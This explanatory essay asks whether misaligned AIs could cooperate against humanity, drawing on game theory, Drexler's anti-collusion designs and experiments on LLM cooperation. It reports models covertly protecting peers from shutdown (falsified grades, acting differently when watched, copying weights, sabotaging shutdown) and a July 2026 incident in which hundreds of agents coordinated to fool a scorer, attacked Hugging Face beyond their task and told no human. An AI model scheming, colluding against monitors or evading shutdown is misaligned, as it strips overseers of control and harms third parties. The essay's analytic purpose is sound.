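A program that always betrays cannot exploit FairBot. As long as the formal system proves only true statements, it contains no proof that such a program cooperates, so FairBot betrays that program too. An extra comment in the other program's code makes no difference, because FairBot tries to prove what the program will do. The 2016 paper extends the idea to programs that have limited time to search for a proof.

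These results refute the claim that intelligence by itself prevents cooperation, even in a single round. They are much weaker evidence about real AIs. FairBot is a few lines long and makes one choice, whereas a modern AI model contains billions of numbers set by training, and nobody can prove how it will behave in every new situation. A superintelligence might design AIs that were easier to analyse. Even then, its partner would have to be sure that the code it had read was the code actually running, and that no copy with different instructions existed elsewhere. That would probably require inspecting hardware, much as countries inspect one another's weapons under a treaty.

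Some people think superintelligences could cooperate without reading any code. An agent playing against an exact copy of itself can expect the copy to make the same choice, so the only possible results are 3 each or 1 each. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, a post online by December 2023, describes how this might extend to AIs that are not copies. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with roughly the full range of human abilities.) The idea is that some ways of reasoning are better than others, so superintelligences would come to reason alike and could predict one another.

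Even the case of exact copies is disputed, because one copy's choice does not cause the other's. The argument is weaker still for AIs that are not copies, because even two excellent chess programs often choose different moves, and the AIs would also differ in their goals and information. The post calls such arguments plausible but does not rely on them.

### A battle royale

According to the second argument against cooperation, AIs with different goals are enemies and will fight to the death. An AI that wants to turn the universe into paperclips and one that wants to turn it into pencils cannot both succeed. Even a software update could create an enemy, because an old version that wants blue paperclips has as much to fear from a new version that wants red ones as from an unrelated AI.

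Each AI then has to decide when to attack. Waiting gives it time to grow stronger, but it also gives people time to build more rivals. In a simple model, an AI's chance of final victory is its chance of defeating humanity divided by the number of AIs that would then fight each other for control. Suppose an AI has a 1 per cent chance of defeating humanity today, and this chance doubles every year. If it is the only such AI now and the number of AIs grows by half each year, after six years it has a 64 per cent chance of defeating humanity and there are about 11 AIs. Its chance of final victory has risen from 1 per cent to 5.6 per cent, so waiting was worthwhile. But if the number of AIs triples every year, waiting one year lowers its chance of final victory to about 0.7 per cent, so it should attack at once even though it will almost certainly fail.

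On this view, people would see weak AIs attack and fail before a strong one was ready to try. An AI might also help people by exposing a rival's plot in order to win their trust. If one AI came close to winning, the others would all have a reason to side with humanity against it.

This is a fair challenge to anyone who expects AIs to want the whole universe. Less ambitious AIs, such as Grace's weak pseudo-agents, would have much less to fight about.

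The argument also treats different goals as opposite goals. The opposite of a paperclip maximizer is an AI that wants as few paperclips as possible. Any gain for one is a loss for the other, so they have nothing to trade. But a paperclip maximizer and a pencil maximizer would each rather have half the universe than be destroyed, so they have a reason to look for a deal.

### Why a deal can beat a fight

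Suppose two AIs are competing for 100 units of resources. Each has a 50 per cent chance of winning a fight, and the fight would destroy 20 units. The winner would get the remaining 80, so each AI expects

0.5 × 80 = 40.

Any split that gives each of them more than 40, such as 50 each or 45 and 55, is better for both than fighting. Goldstein uses the same odds and losses in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* to explain the bargaining model of war, which he takes mainly from a 1995 paper by James Fearon.

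The AIs do not have to be equally strong. If A has a 70 per cent chance of winning, it expects 56 from a fight and B expects 24, so both gain from any deal that gives A between 56 and 76. The range is 20 units wide because that is how much they save by not fighting, so a more destructive war would leave more room for a deal.

An AI that considered anything less than total control worthless would reject every split. But two such AIs could toss a coin for total control, which would give each the same 50 per cent chance without destroying anything. This would work only if the loser accepted the result when it could still fight.

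### Why bargains fail

Fearon gives two main reasons why wars still happen. One is that each side has private information about its own strength and a reason to exaggerate it. If each AI in the example believes it has a 70 per cent chance of winning, each expects 56 units from a fight, and no division of 100 units can give both that much. If each believes its chance is 60 per cent, each expects 48, and an equal split still satisfies both. With these losses, a deal becomes impossible when the two estimates add up to more than 125 per cent.

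The other reason is that the sides may be unable to commit themselves. Suppose there are 100 units to divide this year and 1,000 in the years after that, and a fight destroys a fifth of whatever is still to come. A and B are equally strong today, but next year A will have a 90 per cent chance of winning. If B fights now, it expects

0.5 × 0.8 × 1,100 = 440.

If B waits, A could give B all 100 units this year. But next year A will expect 0.9 × 0.8 × 1,000 = 720 from a fight, so it will let B have at most 280. B can get no more than 380 by waiting, so it attacks now. An equal split of everything would have given each 550, but B knows that A would have no reason to honour that deal once A was stronger.

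Goldstein argues that both problems would be unusually serious between AIs and people. Tests of AI ability are hard to translate into a chance of winning a war, and there has been no earlier war between people and AIs to learn from. People might also be overconfident because they think of AIs as tools. Commitment would be difficult because AI systems are likely to keep improving, perhaps in sudden jumps, and because some compromises would themselves change the balance of power. For example, an AI that agreed to let people install an off switch would be less able to resist their later demands.

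He adds that AIs and people might find it hard to keep a war limited. Human armies can each spare the other side's cities and expect the same in return, but AIs may have no cities or civilians for people to spare.

Goldstein discusses AIs about as powerful as humanity. He says this kind of analysis would not apply to vastly stronger AIs, just as it does not apply to a person stepping on an anthill.

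The same obstacles could break up an alliance among AIs. If one AI improves much faster than its partners, they have a reason to attack it early. Private information might be a smaller problem if AIs can test one another's abilities or inspect one another's code. Under the bargaining model, deals seem likely between AIs that are well informed and improving at similar rates, and much less likely when one AI is rapidly overtaking the rest.

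### Drexler's plan to prevent collusion

Goldstein suggests making collective action by AIs harder, for instance by building them in very different ways. He borrows an example from the economist Thomas Schelling. A man with six bullets can hold off a mob of twenty if its members cannot coordinate, even though they would win if they all rushed him.

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, has made a more detailed proposal. People would ask several AI systems to propose plans and others to look for faults in them, instead of relying on one superintelligent agent. People would then choose a plan, specialised systems would carry out its steps, and further systems would check the work. Drexler first set out the idea in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) and repeated it in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025). He says that Marvin Minsky urged him to publish it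 around 1990.

Drexler accepts that these systems might want to deceive people. But he argues that people can arrange them in ways that make it very hard for them to work together to deceive anyone.

| Makes collusion easier | Makes collusion harder |
|---|---|
| Few AIs | Many AIs |
| The plot works even if some refuse | One refusal ruins the plot |
| Similar histories and goals | Different histories and opposed goals |
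| Free communication | A few controlled channels |
| Repeated decisions that others can see | Single decisions that others mostly cannot see |
| All know the situation | AIs lack shared knowledge of the situation |

Suppose a dangerous plan succeeds only if every AI checking it stays silent, and each has a 90 per cent chance of staying silent. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them stay silent is 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 35 per cent, with ten AIs, and about 0.5 per cent with fifty. If they are copies that always decide alike, the chance remains 90 per cent however many there are, which is why Drexler wants the AIs to differ from one another as well as be numerous.

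He also thinks these arrangements would be practical, because people already want several opinions on difficult questions and systems that forget each job give more stable results. One commenter under *A Common-Sense Case* describes an AI that would have little opportunity to plot, since it checks a hospital patient's treatment, loses all memory of it, and milliseconds later is checking whether a building is sound.

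In an online exchange, Yudkowsky objected that if 20 entities much smarter than people can all do better by cooperating, it is arrogant to assume that people can stop them. He argued that each could model the others and cooperate with those likely to cooperate in return. Drexler answered that this did not address his proposal, and that dismissing a promising approach would require something like a theorem, not general remarks about smart entities.

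Drexler has the stronger argument here. Both players in a prisoner's dilemma would do better if both cooperated, but that is not enough to make them cooperate. They need to meet repeatedly, read each other's code, or predict each other well, and Drexler's arrangements are meant to prevent all three. Yudkowsky's suggestion depends on prediction, which is the hardest of these to prevent. An AI trained on much of the internet will know a good deal about how companies build other AIs, even if it has never exchanged a message with one.

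Yudkowsky accepted that people might get fairly weak AIs not to cooperate, but he also asked how those AIs would stop somebody from building stronger ones six months later. Drexler answered that people could first use the weaker AIs to plan and build defences, while other AIs searched those defences for weaknesses. Yudkowsky thought it safer to build one AI that worked only on a narrow engineering problem and never thought about minds, because systems meant to catch one another's lies have to reason about deception, and he preferred that they not have that knowledge.

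Drexler's case is strongest for systems that answer questions under close control. It does not cover a world where many companies release AI agents that remember past work and message one another freely. His arrangements would protect people only if nearly everyone running a dangerous AI used them, or if those who used them built good enough defences in time.

People could also reward an AI for exposing a plot. In the repeated game with *w* at 0.9, cooperation is worth 30. An informer that gets 1 in every later round would gain only if the reward were more than 21. It would also have to trust people not to take back the reward and shut it down. A reputation for keeping promises to AIs could therefore help people divide them.

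### Rivals that ally anyway

*A Common-Sense Case* argues that AIs could ally against people without proofs or identical reasoning. Its example is a tribe visited by two industrial nations that hate each other. A clever member of the tribe offers to help one nation against the other. But the nations' representatives meet far more often with each other than with the tribe. They find out what the tribe is doing, use its offer to bargain in their own disputes, and eventually make a deal at the tribe's expense.

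Because the nations have more chances to make and revise offers, the final deal reflects their interests even if they do not like or fully trust each other. AIs could likewise exchange thousands of proposals while a human committee was reading the first. They might also hide messages in ordinary text without people detecting them.

A strong objection in the comments under the post is that colonial powers often fought one another, and some peoples they encountered did better than others partly because of which side they joined. The commenter's example is the Cherokee, who fared much better than the Susquehannock or the Pequot. The author asked how often the colonised ended up better off, and the commenter agreed that they generally did not. This history suggests that rivalry among the strong can help the weak, but only to a limited extent.

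The same commenter expects AIs with some concern for people to form an alliance with humanity, and the others to form a less stable alliance against it. This seems at least as plausible as all AIs uniting. It requires that people have already made some powerful AIs care about them, and that those AIs can tell which others they can trust.

### Would people be safer if AIs could not cooperate?

If no AI can defeat humanity alone, a failure to cooperate could prevent a takeover but make a smaller disaster more likely. An AI that expects to lose its chance has a reason to attack before it is ready, and even a failed attack could kill many people. AIs fighting each other would probably attack power stations and networks that both their enemies and people rely on. In the bargaining example, the 20 units destroyed could include hospitals and farms. The war might also leave one AI in control, with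 no rivals left that people could turn against it.

AIs also don't need a common plan to threaten a government. Goldstein compares the possible conflict to a guerrilla war in which many poorly coordinated AIs each do some damage. Together they could make a country ungovernable, although this would not amount to taking lasting control.

Hendrycks describes how people could lose control through competition alone. AIs differ, and companies copy those that do best and abandon the rest. He argues that this process would work like natural selection and favour *selfish* AIs, meaning ones whose behaviour helps them spread at others' expense. An AI can be selfish in this sense without intending to be, like a cuckoo that lays its egg in another bird's nest. For example, an AI told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it, so it may make more money. Firms that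 refuse to use such AIs, or that insist on checking every decision, may lose business to firms that do neither.

On this account, AIs could displace people while competing fiercely with one another. Hendrycks also expects any cooperation that evolved among AIs to leave people out. Partners return favours only while each has something the other wants, and he points out that people seldom cooperate with ravens. His argument is weaker where customers and courts can punish bad behaviour. Buyers may prefer obedient AIs, much as farmers have bred dogs for obedience for thousands of years, but this selection works only while buyers can see what the AIs are doing.

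It may even be dangerous if AIs cannot cooperate. Smith hopes that people can call in one AI to repair the damage done by another, and a large attack might require many defending AIs to share information and divide the work. If intelligence made cooperation impossible, these defenders would fail too. Someone who expects good AIs to work together against a rogue one has to explain why several misaligned AIs could not do the same. The explanation might be that the good AIs have shared goals or human supervision, but that would mean intelligence alone does not prevent cooperation.

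The strongest argument that rivalry would protect people comes from economics. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, argues that a misaligned superintelligence that wanted wealth would stop short of taking everything under surprisingly weak conditions. One reason is competition between jurisdictions. If people can move between territories run by different AIs, an AI that treats them too badly will lose its workers. Another is that a ruler with a stake in everything people produce has a reason to let them keep producing. An AI that took 30 units a year for four years would get 120, more than one that seized 100 units once.

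This restraint depends on people being able to leave, and on their work being worth more to the AI than the land and energy they use. A self-sufficient AI might have no use for their work. Rival AIs could agree not to accept each other's refugees, much as employers sometimes agree not to hire each other's staff. Even if competition kept any AI from taking everything, people would still live under rulers they had not chosen and could not remove.

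## Testing the claim that smart agents cannot cooperate: experiments and incidents

In games that last many rounds, clever people seem to cooperate more than other people do, which is evidence against the claim that intelligence makes agents betray each other.

In a 2008 paper, the economist Garett Jones collected results from repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments at American universities. Students cooperated 5 to 8 per cent more often for every extra 100 points in their university's average score on the SAT, an admissions test. This comparison is rough, because high-scoring universities differ from others in many ways. In 2019 Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos published a better test. They sorted people by intelligence into groups that were otherwise very similar, and the members of each group played repeated games with one another. Intelligence had a large positive effect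 on cooperation in the long run. The effect was strong in games where cheating brings a gain now and a loss later, which is where one would expect foresight to help.

Thinking hard about a single decision may have the opposite effect. In a *public goods game*, each player can keep some points or put them into a pot, which the organisers enlarge and share equally among all the players, including those who contributed nothing. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) describes an experiment by Rand and colleagues in which people who decided faster were more likely to contribute. Rand and colleagues concluded that people may cooperate by intuition and become more selfish when they reflect, though researchers still debate this. The two sets of results are compatible, because someone who thinks harder is more likely to notice both that a stranger cannot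 retaliate and that a regular partner can.

### Reasoning models in social dilemmas

Li and Shirado tested whether language models behave the same way. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a four-player public goods game in which the pot doubles. Every point a player contributes returns half a point to each of the four, so the group gains a point but the contributor loses half a point. GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials. When the researchers made it work through the decision in 15 steps, it contributed in only about a third of trials. Asking it to reconsider its first answer also made it much less cooperative.

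They then compared ordinary models with *reasoning models*, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. The table shows how many times out of 100 each model cooperated in games it played only once.

| Ordinary model → reasoning model | Public goods game | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 (OpenAI) | 96 → 20 | 95 → 16 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking (Google) | 100 → 2 | 96 → 3 |
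| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 (DeepSeek) | 23 → 0 | 3 → 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → the same with extended thinking (Anthropic) | 99 → 93 | 100 → 96 |

This is the best experimental support for the objection, since cooperation fell with extra reasoning in all four model families. But Claude's fell only slightly, so a model can reason at length and still cooperate. DeepSeek-V3 hardly cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma even without extra reasoning. How a company trains its models seems to matter at least as much as whether they reason. The results for o1 and Flash Thinking also match what game theory predicts for selfish players in a single game with strangers, and don't show that these models would betray a regular partner.

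In longer games, Li and Shirado put GPT-4o and o1 into groups of four for ten rounds. All-GPT-4o groups earned an average of 3,932 points, while all-o1 groups earned 740. In groups with two of each, GPT-4o initially cooperated 95 per cent of the time, but the group's overall cooperation rate ended below 50 per cent. The o1 players earned more than their GPT-4o partners by free-riding on their contributions, but groups with more o1 players earned less overall.

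The researchers told the players that future interactions were uncertain, but not how many rounds there would be. A player that expected each round to be the last had no reason to invest in a partnership. The researchers also kept the stakes small, and o1 had cooperated somewhat more in trials with larger ones. The ten-round games therefore show that o1 did not discover the benefits of cooperation by itself in these conditions, but not that it was incapable of doing so.

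Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, gave players a way to enforce cooperation. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. Each round, every player received 20 tokens, chose one of two groups to join, and decided how much to contribute to that group's pot. Members of one of the groups could then spend tokens to reward or punish others. Each punishment took one token from the punisher and three from the victim.

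Four ordinary models were never free riders, which the researchers define as players that contribute 5 tokens or fewer. Llama 3.3 70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, slightly more than the 18.3 that people contributed in the experiment this one is based on. But o1-mini was a free rider 69 per cent of the time and o1-preview 51 per cent. o3-mini was a free rider 7 per cent of the time on its lowest reasoning setting, never on the middle one, and 30 per cent of the time on the highest, so more reasoning did not steadily make it more selfish.

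The players could not talk to each other. They received new labels every round, so nobody could build a reputation or recognise someone who had cheated earlier. Players in the enforcing group could punish a cheat at once but could not refuse to deal with it again. A group of AIs planning something together could probably do both.

All these models date from 2024 or early 2025. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer ones, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 Nano and Grok 4.20. Each played ten-round prisoner's dilemmas against a copy of itself, 10,000 games in all. The researchers multiplied every penalty in the game by the same number, which should make no difference, because penalties of 2, 6 and 10 pose the same problem as 20, 60 and 100. But changing the scale changed how often the models cooperated, and different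 models often shifted in opposite directions.

The language of the instructions mattered too, although the Chinese and Arabic versions listed penalties but mistakenly told the models to maximise a reward. The oddest result was that, when no penalty was above 1, all five models cooperated more if the instructions called them selfish than if they called them cooperative.

Han and colleagues conclude that a model's cooperation rate is not a fixed trait. This weakens the case that reasoning makes AIs selfish, since the results might be quite different in another version of the same game. It equally weakens any claim that a model is reliably cooperative because it cooperated in one version.

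### When helping costs nothing

In a social dilemma, every player has a reason to be selfish. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) removed that reason to test whether models would help when they lost nothing by helping.

Ten copies of a model played for 20 rounds. The researchers divided 100 pieces of information among the players, and each player always had two tasks that needed four pieces each. A public list showed who held what. Players could ask for a piece, send one, or submit a finished task, as often as they liked and free of charge. A player that sent a piece kept a copy. Only the player that submitted a task earned money from it, but the researchers instructed every player to maximise the whole group's revenue.

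The best policy is simple: each agent asks for what it needs, sends whatever others ask for, and submits tasks as soon as they are ready. A program that followed this policy completed 204 tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79 per cent of that total, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 65 per cent, and OpenAI's o3-mini reached 50 per cent. The more capable o3 reached only 17 per cent.

Across the eight models, capability did not predict performance. The study measured capability by Chatbot Arena ranking, which is based on which answers people prefer. The correlation with performance was 0.16 (p = 0.71), and one at least that strong would often arise by chance. With only eight models, a correlation must be about 0.7 to be statistically significant, so the study cannot rule out a real connection. But it does not support the idea that capability reduces cooperation in general, despite the result for o3.

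A low score could mean that a model was unwilling to help or that it played badly. To separate these explanations, Yadav and colleagues automated one half of the exchange at a time. In one version, the system sent every necessary request and the model had to decide whether to answer, so a low group score meant the players were probably withholding information. In another version, the system answered every request truthfully, but the model had to request the right pieces and submit its tasks, so a low score suggested incompetence. The table gives the results for five of the models as a percentage of the best possible total.

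| Model | Ordinary game | System makes the requests | System answers the requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

GPT-4.1 mini seems mostly incompetent at this game, since it did badly even when it was sure to get an answer. o3 did almost perfectly when it was sure to get answers, so its main problem seems to have been that it would not share. Its private reasoning supports this, as about 39 per cent of its recorded thoughts included plans to withhold information or use it as leverage, compared with none for Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. It described one piece of information as "a great bargaining chip", although the game had no market and o3 could gain nothing by bargaining.

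The results for o3-mini are harder to explain. In the ordinary game it answered about 95 per cent of requests, but its score fell from 50 to 17 per cent when the system made the requests automatically. Unwillingness to share should not appear only when requests are automated. Perhaps the large number of requests confused it, or perhaps it shared more readily when it was also asking for things. In the automated version it scored barely higher than o3, so their difference in the ordinary game is poor evidence that the more capable model is less willing to help.

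Small changes made o3 much more cooperative. A bonus worth a tenth of a task's value for each piece it sent nearly tripled its output, from 17 to about 49 per cent of the best possible total. Spelling out the best policy raised its output by 83 per cent. If a small bonus or a clearer instruction can do this much, o3's reluctance to help would not be a dependable safeguard, because a person or another AI could pay or instruct such agents to work together.

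### Models that protect other models

Some models have helped other models without being asked. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), Potter, Song and colleagues tested whether models would protect another AI from being shut down. Every model they tested did so in some way, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1.

In a typical test, a critic model had an ordinary job, such as grading another model's work, and learned about their relationship from documents it came across while doing the job. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), Dawn Song, who led the research, said the instructions never mentioned protecting anyone. Some critics graded accurately when they appeared to think people were watching, but otherwise falsified the scores or saved a copy of the other model elsewhere. Others deliberately made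 errors in their work or changed settings so that the shutdown would fail.

This is good evidence against the idea that capable models always look after only themselves, but weaker evidence that they can form alliances. The model under threat did not have to offer anything in return or keep a promise, so the experiment tested something closer to loyalty than to cooperation between partners. The scenarios were also artificial, so finding the behaviour in every model does not show that it would be common in ordinary work. Changing the wording might remove it, as it did with models' resistance to their own shutdown.

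The researchers suggested two explanations, copied human loyalty and an aversion to harm. Duke University's *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That* (2026) links the second to safety training. A later replication, *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, compared versions of a small model, OLMo-3-7B, from successive stages of its later training. The tendency to protect others stayed almost equally strong throughout, though the form of misbehaviour changed. If this later training were the main cause, the tendency should have grown from stage to stage, so the result somewhat favours the idea that loyalty comes from human writing. But the earliest version compared had already had some training in following instructions, and a small model may not be a good guide to large ones.

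### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 cooperated without any experimenter arranging it. They were supposed to work alone and first had to find each other.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of how the agents worked together. Hjalmar Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and written reasoning. OpenAI could remove confidential material from the report, but the three investigators say that nothing important to their conclusions is missing except where they note it.

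OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible, and agents given those tasks began to look for ways to cheat. On 8 July one of them left a request for help on a system the agents shared. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

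The agents' main aim was to fool the program that would score their work. They had already found a way to produce the right answers, but they believed the scorer would read the record of each agent's actions and reject answers obtained improperly. Hundreds of them cooperated for days to get around this check. They hoped that Hugging Face held information about how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they had.

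#### Division of labour

Much of the early work went through one coordinator. The older agent that had started the message board gave the coordinator its notes because the coordinator had the same task and a much larger remaining budget. While it was active, the coordinator sent about a tenth of the assignments on the board, and the agents that accepted them often passed on parts of the work. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, 9 had received work from this coordinator, directly or through other agents.

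During the attack on Hugging Face, other agents took over as coordinators and divided the work into separate parts. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 per cent quickly joined in.

Wijk and colleagues think the group achieved things that one agent of similar ability could not have, even with much more time. They are less sure how much the coordination helped overall, since some of it may have been a distraction. By 13 July the agents had still not found a general way to fool the scorer.

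The group may also have depended heavily on a few members. Early on 12 July many agents stopped at the same moment, including all of the attack's most important coordinators that the investigators had identified. The investigators do not know why, but they suspect that something outside the agents' control ended their runs. The attack then faded, partly because it had not produced anything useful about the scorer.

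#### Agents that risked their own tasks

Some of the group's experiments could make the agent running them fail its own task. Coordinators appointed recruiters to find volunteers, mostly among agents that had nearly used up their budgets. One agent promised to take part in a risky experiment and then tried to put it off for two hours. Another urged it to keep its word, arguing that the results could save hundreds of others, and the first agent seems to have agreed. Peers also persuaded an agent that still had a very large budget. It wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

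Here, agents often helped most near the end. Theory predicts almost the reverse for selfish players, who should stop helping as the last round approaches.

However, these agents may have had little to lose. Many believed that the scorer would fail them anyway, because the record of their work showed that they had seen the answer improperly. The agent that first proposed one of these experiments thought its own submission would probably pass. It had been helpful while helping carried little risk, and it prepared to run a version of the experiment. Minutes before submitting, it removed the experiment because it decided that the benefit did not justify the risk to its score.

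Wijk and colleagues did not notice any agents free-riding by leaving the shared work to others while they concentrated on their own tasks. Agents usually shared their discoveries without asking for anything in return, and rarely made explicit trades. The researchers also had an AI analyse why 100 agents joined the attack. It found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, while 21 mentioned helping others or strengthening the group. Most therefore had a reason of their own to join, whether or not they also cared about the group.

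#### Quarrels and refusals

The agents developed rules to keep out of each other's way. An agent could own a piece of work, ask others to hold off, or veto a proposal. When the owner of one shared file stopped responding, another agent announced a countdown, waited for objections, and replaced the file. The owner later returned and thanked the agent that had replaced it.

The rules often failed. One agent gave others only about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal, and went ahead when nobody replied. Another asked everyone to wait, found that someone had overwritten its work anyway, and wrote that the culprit was reckless or malign. On 13 July an agent accidentally posted under another's name, which set off an action nobody wanted. Some agents then began to sign their messages with a code that others could check, although at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking it.

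As we would expect from theory, the agents had trouble knowing whose promises to rely on. After five days they had not solved this problem, but they had begun to build the means to do so without human help.

Refusals were rare. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that recognised the attack as malicious and took no part. Another continued with the attack but avoided an action that could have disabled Hugging Face's machines. A third asked the group for permission to email a researcher to get access to some data. A peer vetoed the idea because it would have meant manipulating a real person, and the agent obeyed. More often, agents noted that the attack was outside their task and carried on. One explained, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

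No agent told a human what was happening, and the investigators found only three to six that considered it. This weakens the hope that one AI will expose another's plot. But OpenAI had not offered these agents a reward for reporting, and some saw no obvious way to do it. Agents with a simple reporting channel and a reason to trust it might behave differently.

#### How much the evidence can bear

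The records were far too long for the three investigators to read in six days, so they had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, do most of the reading. These copies made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. About 5 per cent of those agents were copies of the same model. The investigators saw no sign that the model had misled them, but they could not rule it out. They also warn that it may have made the agents seem better coordinated than they were.

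The 1,200 agents were also a small minority of those that OpenAI had started. Most had been given impossible tasks and had looked for a way to cheat, so they are a poor guide to how an average agent would respond to an invitation to join a plot. About 95 per cent of them were copies of one model, which OpenAI described as highly persistent and had not intended to release.

### What may reconcile the results

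In one study, o3 refused to share information that it could have given at no disadvantage to itself. About a year later, hundreds of agents shared nearly everything they found, and some gave up their own chances for the benefit of others. The studies do not explain this difference, so what follows is interpretation.

The most likely explanation is that the agents on the message board shared an aim. In a public goods game, a player can always score higher by keeping its points. On the board, a way to fool the scorer would have worked for nearly everyone, and an agent would have lost nothing by sharing it. Individual and group interests therefore conflicted less than in a prisoner's dilemma, at least until an agent had to risk its own task.

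Most of the agents were copies of one model, which probably also helped. Wijk and colleagues noticed that agents often understood messages that seemed too short to make sense, perhaps because they had the same training and similar tasks. But copies do not always cooperate. Groups consisting only of o1 did badly in Li and Shirado's games, and all ten players in the group that scored 17 per cent were copies of o3.

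Communication and repeated contact may also matter. Agents on the board could explain a plan, make a promise and remind each other of it days later, and they usually kept the same name. Players in the seven-player games could do none of this. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues might have found less free-riding if their players had been able to talk and recognise one another, which would be easy to test.

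The free-sharing game is the hardest result to fit into this account. Its players were copies of one model, could send each other information freely for 20 rounds, and had instructions to work for the whole group, yet o3 still withheld information. One remaining difference is that each player could see all players' earnings. Hiding this and other shared information raised o3's output by 22 per cent, so a sense of competition may have contributed. The other is training. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents on the message board had learned to collaborate with other agents in some settings, which could explain much of what they did.

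If training is the main cause, intelligence doesn't explain o3's reluctance or the later agents' helpfulness. Developers shape how cooperative their agents are, partly by accident, and customers who want teams of agents will give them a reason to make agents more cooperative. An AI that has learned to work well with other agents may also cooperate with them on projects that people don't approve of.

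Cooperation between AIs with conflicting aims is the hardest case, and it remains mostly untested. The agents on the message board came from one company and wanted nearly the same thing. AIs from rival companies with conflicting aims would have less in common and more reason to cheat. Researchers could put such agents in a closed environment with a harmless prize that they could win only by breaking the rules together. If the agents still formed a group and kept their agreements, the objection would be very weak. If they cooperated only when their goals matched, or reported each other as soon as it was easy to, rivalry between AIs would offer more protection than the events of July suggest.
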